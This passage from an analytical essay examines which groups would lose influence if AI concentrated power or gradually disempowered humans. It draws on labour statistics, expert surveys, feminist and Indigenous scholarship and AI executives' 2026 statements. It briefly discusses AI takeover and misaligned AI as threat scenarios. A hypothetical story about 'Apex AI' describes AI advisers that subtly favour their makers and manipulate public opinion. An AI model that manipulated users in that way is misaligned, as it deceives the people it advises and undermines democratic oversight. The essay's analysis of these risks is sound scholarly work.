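Economic growth could also concentrate power without a coup. A government that received most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care about its voters. A country or company that controlled the best AI might grow until it produced more than the rest of the world combined. Hadshar calls this speculative, because it would probably have to start with more than half the world's output and then keep others from copying its technology.

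The remaining danger is that people would not understand what was happening in time to stop it. Companies might keep their most capable systems secret or sell AI advisers that subtly favour the companies' interests. They could also use AI to tailor their lobbying to each legislator. Hadshar thinks such interference would not be enough by itself but would make the other two routes easier.

She illustrates this with a story about an invented American company, Apex AI. In 2032 the president tries to stop Apex from merging with a rival. AI systems built on Apex's technology forecast an economic collapse if he succeeds, and his proposal fails. When citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, the advisers recommend it, because the two companies made most of them. By 2035 the US economy has tripled in size while other countries have stagnated. The losers include the president, the voters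 who elected him and nearly everyone outside the United States.

Much of the critics' objection does not apply to Hadshar's warning, because she does not assume that humanity shares control now. She thinks opponents of a regime with an AI workforce and army might have even less power than disenfranchised groups have had in the past, because strikes and uprisings would no longer hurt the regime. People without votes could therefore lose the leverage that strikes and uprisings give them now.

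Hadshar also worries that the losses would last. A government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values indefinitely, even after the dictator died. She asks readers to imagine that the Victorians had made their moral blind spots permanent. If they had, English wives might still have no legal right to their own wages.

The profile, unlike the critics' work, treats nearly everyone as a single group of losers. By Hadshar's count, almost six billion people live without free and fair elections. For them, extreme concentration of power might replace one set of rulers they cannot vote out with another. They would still lose some protection, because the new rulers would not need them. People in democracies would lose that protection and an effective vote.

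Hadshar also says little about who the few winners would be. No woman has been president of the United States or led China's Communist Party, and men run OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. If ten people from these governments and companies ended up in control, most or all would probably be men. Their sex would help explain who won but not who lost, because about four billion other men would lose influence along with the women.

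Hadshar expects even most of today's powerful people to oppose the concentration of power, because a rival might defeat them. A billionaire and a textile worker would then share an interest in preventing it, though not an equal stake, since the billionaire might remain rich under the new rulers. She accepts that everyone else might become rich too, and that rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to torture dissidents. But people's wealth and safety would still depend on the rulers' goodwill.

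*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey that asked 272 experts how dangerous different AI risks were. They answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. On average, they gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, and an 11% chance with practical measures. Their estimates for misaligned AI were similar, at about 17% and 9%.

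These figures cover more than Hadshar's scenario, so they don't estimate how likely it is. The survey counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts also considered concentration of power and unfair distribution of AI's benefits together. A recession that hurt mainly the poor could meet this definition without putting a small group in charge.

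The experts did agree that AI users were most at risk, judging them extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. Across most of the 24 risks in the survey, they considered AI developers moderately to highly vulnerable, and companies that supply computing power and data only minimally vulnerable. This fits Davidson's prediction that losses would fall mainly on people who do not own or run AI. But the category "AI users" includes both bankers and typists, and the survey did not divide it by sex, race or nationality.

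### Which workers would lose influence first

The order of losses is easier to study in the labour market, because AI already does some of the work there. In 2025 the United Nations' International Labour Organization estimated that generative AI could do some of the tasks of about a quarter of the world's workers. The most exposed jobs employed 4.7% of working women and 2.4% of working men. The gap was wider in rich countries (9.6% of working women and 3.5% of working men), largely because women there do much of the clerical work.

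Exposure was also greater in rich countries, at about a third of jobs, than in the poorest, at about a ninth. A secretary in Germany may therefore lose her bargaining power before a farm labourer in Malawi does, although the labourer has less influence to begin with. AI programs cannot hoe a field, and few employers in Malawi can afford machines that could. The weakest people may not lose influence first, but those who lose it later may have fewer savings and less help from their governments. The estimates describe which tasks AI could do in early 2025 and do not predict how many people employers would replace.

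Age also matters, because young people may lose the chance to gain influence at work before older people lose what they have. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of the job market and finds little change across whole economies. In the industries most exposed to AI, however, firms hired fewer junior staff while the number of senior staff held steady or grew. Some studies found that AI tools helped less experienced workers most, which would narrow the gap. But these workers were using AI to help with their own work, and Sharp and colleagues doubt that the benefit would last if AI ran the whole process.

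In the long run, every kind of worker might lose influence. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work, and finds that labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, so they do not have to fall to zero. But if the economy grows fast enough, even well-paid workers would have a negligible share of it, and employers would lose little from a strike.

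People in poorer countries could also lose influence that they have not yet gained. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* notes that developing countries catch up with richer ones mainly by importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive. Full automation would remove this way of catching up. In Ross's account, textile factories gave Moroccan and Tunisian women wages and chances to organise, which later helped them gain political influence. If machines made all the clothes, women in countries without such factories might never get that chance. Their loss would be large, but almost all of it would be influence they might otherwise have gained.

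AI could also change people's influence outside work. Sharp and colleagues expect much to depend on who can use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision. People may differ in whether they can get an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. A property company might use hundreds of agents to search court records and negotiate with its tenants, while a tenant might have one free agent that is slower and cannot open the same records. Unlike earlier tools, which helped people argue their own case, agents can negotiate against each other directly.

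People with access to an agent may still be unable to use it well, for example because it works poorly in their language. People who cannot afford a lawyer may depend on an agent more and suffer more when it fails. But a cheap agent could also help poor people fill in forms and claim benefits they would otherwise miss. ChatGPT spread quickly in low- and middle-income countries, partly because people can use it in ordinary language.

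Sharp and colleagues propose measuring how many agents people at different income levels use, and how much paid agents outperform free ones. They do not systematically examine how race, sex, class or disability affects access. It is therefore unclear whether agents will reduce the influence of marginalised groups before AI takes their jobs, or give these groups some influence they lacked.

The table separates the two possible endings of gradual disempowerment, because leaders would lose influence in one and keep it in the other.

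| Scenario | Leaders of powerful states and AI companies | Workers who can vote freely | Workers who cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Lose the most influence, and perhaps their lives | Lose all influence, and perhaps their lives | Lose what little influence they had, and perhaps their lives |
| Gradual disempowerment of all humans | Lose influence last, perhaps while keeping their wealth and titles | Lose bargaining power, then much of the effect of their votes | Lose their bargaining power, often their main influence |
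| Gradual disempowerment of most humans | Keep their influence or gain more | Lose bargaining power, and depend on leaders to respect their votes | Lose their bargaining power and depend on leaders' goodwill |
| Extreme power concentration | A few gain almost all influence, and the others lose theirs | Lose both bargaining power and an effective vote | Get rulers who do not need them |

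## Protecting present influence or widening it

Workers who cannot vote have little influence to lose in any of these scenarios, but they or their children might have gained more in a future without AI. A permanent loss of human influence would end that chance. Groups with little influence now may therefore have much more at stake than their present share of it suggests.

### The chance of a fair share

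This argument has three premises: excluded groups have often won influence later, AI could make their exclusion permanent, and losing the prospect of influence is a loss even for people who have never had any.

The history of the vote supports the claim that exclusion can end, although it later returned for women in New Jersey and Black voters in the Cape Colony. It is harder to establish that exclusion caused by AI would be permanent. In *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies could adapt to AI, shares Kulveit and colleagues' fear of a state that no longer needs its people's taxes or military service. He thinks such a state might leave them "only a small seat at the negotiating table", or none. Excluded groups often used the state's need for them to gain inclusion, so AI could take away their best means of ending their exclusion.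 Other means might remain, such as the old treaties with which the Muscogee won their case, but the Muscogee also needed a court whose rulings the state would obey.

The claim about lost prospects is easier to accept. Tearing up someone's lottery ticket before the draw takes something from them, even though they haven't won anything yet. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point about humanity's long-term potential in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. Kulveit and colleagues cite him when they argue that people who lived comfortably in an economy they could no longer direct would still have lost an enormous amount.

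Ord usually writes about the potential of humanity as a whole, but he also discusses wrongs that some groups have done to others, including genocide and land theft. He suggests that those who benefited may still be able to make partial amends, and that an existential catastrophe would remove the last chance to do so. On this view, a people with a claim to stolen land has a particular interest in humanity's future.

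The value of a prospect depends on how likely it is to come true. Suppose a group has a share *s* of all influence, a fair share would be *f*, and the group has a probability *p* of reaching it if no catastrophe happens. Its expected share is then

$$(1-p)\,s + p f$$

In the earlier example of 100 people, the poorest fifty hold 2% of influence, and an equal split would give them 50%. If they have a one-in-ten chance of an equal split and otherwise stay at 2%, their expected share is 6.8%, so most of what they could lose is influence they do not yet have.

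The most powerful person holds 40% now and would hold 1% after an equal split, so if the chance of that split is 10%, that person's expected share is 36.1%. The fifty together have more to lose than this one person only if the chance of an equal split is above about 44%. The claim that marginalised groups have the most to lose therefore requires either optimism about their prospects or the view that a little influence matters more to people who have hardly any.

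### Being told to wait

Critics can reply that marginalised groups have heard promises about the future before. In April 1963, eight white clergymen in Birmingham, Alabama, called the city's civil rights demonstrations unwise and untimely. They said they understood Black residents' impatience but urged them to use the courts and negotiation. Martin Luther King Jr. answered from the city's jail that "wait" had almost always meant "never". He wrote that Birmingham's shopkeepers had promised to take down their humiliating racial signs, but most of them had stayed up or soon returned. He also rejected the idea that time alone cures injustice.

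King's answer matters for *p* because a group's chance of a fair share depends on what people do for it now. If everyone always has something more urgent to do, that chance may be close to zero. Ord's plan is open to this criticism because it could leave someone waiting a very long time for the return of land. He wants humanity to make itself safe first, then reflect at length on what kind of future it wants, and only then pursue that future.

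The argument from lost prospects does not require this order, however. It requires humans to keep some influence but leaves open when they should share it more fairly. It even gives a reason to share influence soon, because if AI fixed its distribution for good, a group without influence at that moment would never get another chance. When officials drove Black Southerners off the electoral rolls in the 1890s, the loss lasted about seventy years, but later generations could still win the vote back.

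Whether reform can wait depends partly on how much time is available. If an AI takeover were likely within three years, nobody could democratise China first, and preventing the takeover would have to come before most reforms. Postponing reform is much harder to defend if people are more likely to lose influence gradually over decades.

### Peoples who already live after a catastrophe

Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, argues that many Indigenous people in North America already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. He writes mainly about climate change, which other people expect will drive them from their homes and destroy the ecosystems they know. The United States already did both to the Potawatomi when it forced most of them out of the Great Lakes region in the 1830s. *The End of the World, for Whom?* makes a similar point about the climate justice movement,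 many of whose members come from communities that colonisers shattered, and blames "a few white men from a few white nations" for nearly all the decisions that led to the present danger.

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'*, examine popular and academic writing about human extinction and global catastrophe. They conclude that the writers claim to protect humanity but mostly want to secure a future for white people. Mitchell and Chaudhury recommend the futures that Black and Indigenous writers have imagined, in which their peoples help shape what comes next.

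People who have survived one catastrophe can still be harmed by another. The Potawatomi rebuilt their governments and are working to revive their language, and they could lose both. Their recovery also supports the premise that exclusion can end, because American officials had expected them to disappear as a people. They could recover because they still had relatives, some land and a legal relationship with the United States, so a loss that left them nothing to rebuild with would be worse than the one they survived.

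In later essays, Whyte warns that people who believe time is short tend to skip the slow work of gaining consent. Governments that want low-carbon power quickly, for example, may build dams that flood Indigenous land. Similarly, a government might respond to the danger of an AI takeover by putting the strongest systems under the control of a few officials and companies, without asking anyone else. That could make a takeover less likely but extreme power concentration more likely.

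People who write on behalf of the oppressed disagree about talk of the end of the world. According to *Apocalypse from Below*, critics such as Mitchell and Chaudhury worry that it encourages authoritarian and discriminatory policies, but other political theorists have recently tried to reclaim it. These theorists have precedents, including Nat Turner, who led a revolt of enslaved people in Virginia in 1831 and expected a divine judgement in which the last would be first. He had good reason to want the planters' world to end, but he would have gained nothing if machines had taken the planters' place and kept everyone else in the same position.

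### Whether the two causes compete

The argument over priorities became heated in 2023, when Max Tegmark and Geoffrey Hinton put the danger from superhuman AI ahead of present harms such as bias. Both were answering journalists' questions, Tegmark about biometric surveillance and Hinton about the risks Timnit Gebru had described in a paper that led Google to fire her. Silva and Oduro answer that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it.

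Even if Tegmark and Hinton ranked the dangers correctly, the best use of the next million dollars would still depend on how much good each project could do with it. A project that reliably stopped a welfare agency from wrongly cutting off Black claimants might do more good than a poor project to prevent extinction. But if either cause takes attention or money from the other, the supporters of both have a real reason to compete.

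Public concern about existential risks from AI does not seem to displace concern about its immediate harms. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which already concerned them more. Because the experiments measured reactions to a short text, they cannot show how a minister or a foundation would divide a budget.

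The evidence about researchers is harder to interpret. Silva and Oduro found that safety overtook ethics as a share of conference papers, but the conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so ethics could have lost share without losing any researchers. They also cite Roytburg and Miller, who studied co-authorship and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. This shows that the fields are separate, which makes rivalry easier but does not prove it.

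Public institutions offer clearer evidence of competition. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks rather than on bias. With limited staff, the institute had to choose, and its choice disadvantaged the people most exposed to discrimination.

The two concerns can also support each other. Torres, who had earlier doubted that anyone could explain how AI would kill everyone, accused AI companies in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (September 2026) of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. Someone worried about extinction and someone worried about democracy could both share that complaint. A law giving outside auditors access to AI models could likewise help uncover both secret loyalties and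 racial bias, if the auditors looked for both.

### Keeping control where it is or sharing it

"Keeping humans in control" can mean preserving the influence people have now or giving more of it to those who have little. Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies that could do either. They want governments to require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' ownership of assets, and tax AI revenues. They also want faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that faithfully argue for people's interests.

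Who would benefit depends on how governments designed each remedy.

| Remedy | A version that preserves the present pattern | A version that widens influence |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight of critical decisions | The executives and officials who decide now must approve what AI proposes | The people a decision affects can also block it |
| Limits on AI ownership | Today's owners keep their shares | Everyone receives a share with voting rights |
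| Taxes on AI revenues | Governments pay incomes that they can withdraw | Recipients have a legal right to the income and a vote on its level |
| AI delegates | People buy the best delegate they can afford | Everyone gets an equally capable delegate, in their own language |
| More representative democracy | Existing voters are heard faster | Migrants and others without a vote gain one |

Preserving the current distribution of influence would still have some value for people who have little of it. A textile worker who keeps her job, for example, can still strike. But a government could adopt every measure in the middle column without giving her any more influence than she has now.

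Widening influence has its own difficulties. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people come to depend on state payments, the state gains leverage over them. They also think direct democracy might not serve citizens better in the long run, because it would expose the state more directly to harmful shifts in culture. Limits on AI cost money, so companies would have a reason to evade them and countries a reason not to adopt them. The most powerful economies might then be those whose people had the least say. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mostly as stopgaps.

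Feminist proposals begin with the people a system affects. In *Data Feminism for AI*, a 2024 paper, Lauren Klein and Catherine D'Ignazio adapt the principles of their earlier book on data science. They ask researchers to examine who holds power, to challenge unequal power, and to make visible the labour behind a system, such as labelling its training data. They also suggest a new principle of consent. In one of D'Ignazio's projects, researchers and activists in the Americas built software that searches the news for killings of women. The activists decide which cases to record, so the software helps them do work they had already chosen.

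Consent is much harder to apply to an AI model that could affect everyone on Earth. Requiring everyone to agree would let one person stop the project, but letting a majority decide could subject a minority to yet another decision it had opposed. The feminist principles are more explicit about whose influence matters, while Kulveit and colleagues offer more that a state could use to counter competition between countries. Neither provides a complete plan, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has one for gradual disempowerment.

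### Measuring influence group by group

To protect human influence, governments need a way to tell whether it is falling. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of national income that go to labour and to AI, and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. They would also track how much widely consumed cultural material humans create, how complicated laws have become, and whether democratic procedures still affect political outcomes.

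National totals can hide large losses. In an imaginary country, wages make up 60% of national income, of which men earn 36 points and women 24. AI then replaces many clerical workers and raises the pay of electricians. Wages still make up 60%, but men now earn 42 points and women 18, a quarter less than before. Dividing the figure by sex would reveal the loss early, and might also show men what could happen to them when AI reached their jobs. Neither figure would include unpaid care, so a woman who left an office job to look after her father would no longer be counted in either.

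Cultural statistics have the same weakness, since people might still write most of the books in English while AI produced nearly everything in Quechua. A political measure could compare how often laws match what different groups want, but the disputes over Gilens's work show how easily such comparisons go wrong.

Dividing the population separately by sex and by race is not always enough to measure influence. In the 1970s, five Black women sued General Motors, which had hired no Black women at one of its plants before 1964 and later dismissed its newest workers first. The court noted that the company had employed women before then, although those women were white, and it refused to let the five combine their claims of race and sex discrimination. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used the case in 1989 to argue that separate categories can hide people who belong to both. Measures of influence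 would need to count Black women as a separate group, although samples become less reliable as groups get smaller.

Counting people can also endanger them. During the Second World War, the US Census Bureau gave the army figures that helped it find and remove Japanese Americans. D'Ignazio and Klein call this kind of problem the paradox of exposure, in which the people who could gain most from being counted may also face the most danger from it. Groups would have good reason to demand control over such data before supplying it.

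### Which humans AI executives want in charge

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies publicly debated keeping humans in charge. Madison Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should safely hand some authority to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control and that the company trained its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

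Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, used the most inclusive language. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as wanting a future "where all humans have greater agency and empowerment." In that future, women and the poor would not lose influence in absolute terms, but inequality could still grow. If a billionaire could do a thousand times more than before and a tenant could do 1% more, both would have greater agency.

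Sam Altman usually spoke of "people". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he published with Greg Brockman on 30 November, calls for both individual agency and humanity's control over its future. Altman and Brockman also say competition helps prevent power from becoming concentrated. But competition between a few companies lets most people choose between products while giving them very little say in what the companies build.

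Altman had been more specific in June, when he told the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, that "the citizens of the free world make the rules", according to TechRound. By Nord and colleagues' count, about a quarter of the world's people live in democracies. Taken literally, Altman's statement would leave the other three-quarters living under rules made by others, as formerly colonised peoples once did.

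Another of Altman's remarks assumes that the listener already has a voice. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports him saying that curing cancer in exchange for "all agency and control and voice in the future" would be "a terrible sales pitch". A cancer patient under a dictatorship might find the offer attractive, since she would be giving up little that she has now. Her best reason to refuse is that the exchange would take away her children's chance of gaining a voice.

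Amodei defined human control through political institutions. In a reply described in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he said that "legitimate democratic processes" should govern AI. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised better decisions. His answer is the most specific of the executives' answers about how influence is distributed, since a democracy is supposed to give every citizen a vote. It is less specific about people who live outside democracies, or minorities that are always outvoted.

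He also distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The distinction matters less for implicit influence. If AI drove every lorry, it would govern nobody, but drivers could no longer pressure a government by refusing to drive. Amodei accepted that society might slow some uses of AI to limit job losses, but he presented this as a way to give people time to adapt, not to protect their bargaining power.

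The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that nobody had voted for AI companies to build machines that could replace human labour. In Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he argues that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build them. Anthropic once helped survey about 1,000 Americans on the principles Claude should follow, but the company decided how to use their answers. In September, Amodei proposed some form of joint oversight by democratically elected governments and said it would be "the work of years". Lovely points out that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If both estimates are right, the public will get its say only after the most important decisions have been made, the kind of delay King complained about.

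In Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei in turn accuses rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, defends Amodei's record on the question but wonders what democratic control would mean in practice. He thinks none of the companies has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI.

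Ball comes closest to separating how much influence humans have from how it is distributed among them. In *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture published on OpenAI's website as his own view, he describes two possible results of handing the economy to machines. A few people might hold extraordinary power over a "broadly disempowered mass", or everyone might be disempowered together. He treats both as the end of "human primacy". The difference may be small for most people, but in the first case the few in charge would still be human, so humans would keep primacy in a sense that didn't benefit anyone else.

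White executives are not the only people who appeal to humanity. Wes Moore, Maryland's first Black governor, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents." Wynter would associate the word "humanity" with a history of excluding people like Moore, but Moore used it to claim a share for everyone, much as Fanon did.

### Who has a seat

International AI governance favours a small part of humanity. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body examined seven major AI initiatives governments had set up outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, took part in none. The G7 countries contain about a tenth of the world's people. Lovely notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sat at the same table as the G7 leaders when they met in June 2026.

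The UN itself is broader. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. No more than two panel members may come from the same country, and the rules call for a balance of regions and sexes. This gives experts from poorer countries a hearing they lack at the G7. But the panel can only assess evidence, and the Dialogue cannot bind governments or companies. The bodies with the widest membership therefore have the least power, much as women hold most of the seats in the Cuban and Nicaraguan parliaments, which have little power.

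Giving a government a seat also does not ensure that everyone it rules is heard. In 1923 Deskaheh, a Cayuga chief, travelled to Geneva to ask the League of Nations to hear the Haudenosaunee's case against Canada. The Haudenosaunee were not members of the League, but Canada was, and with Britain's help it kept the case off the agenda.
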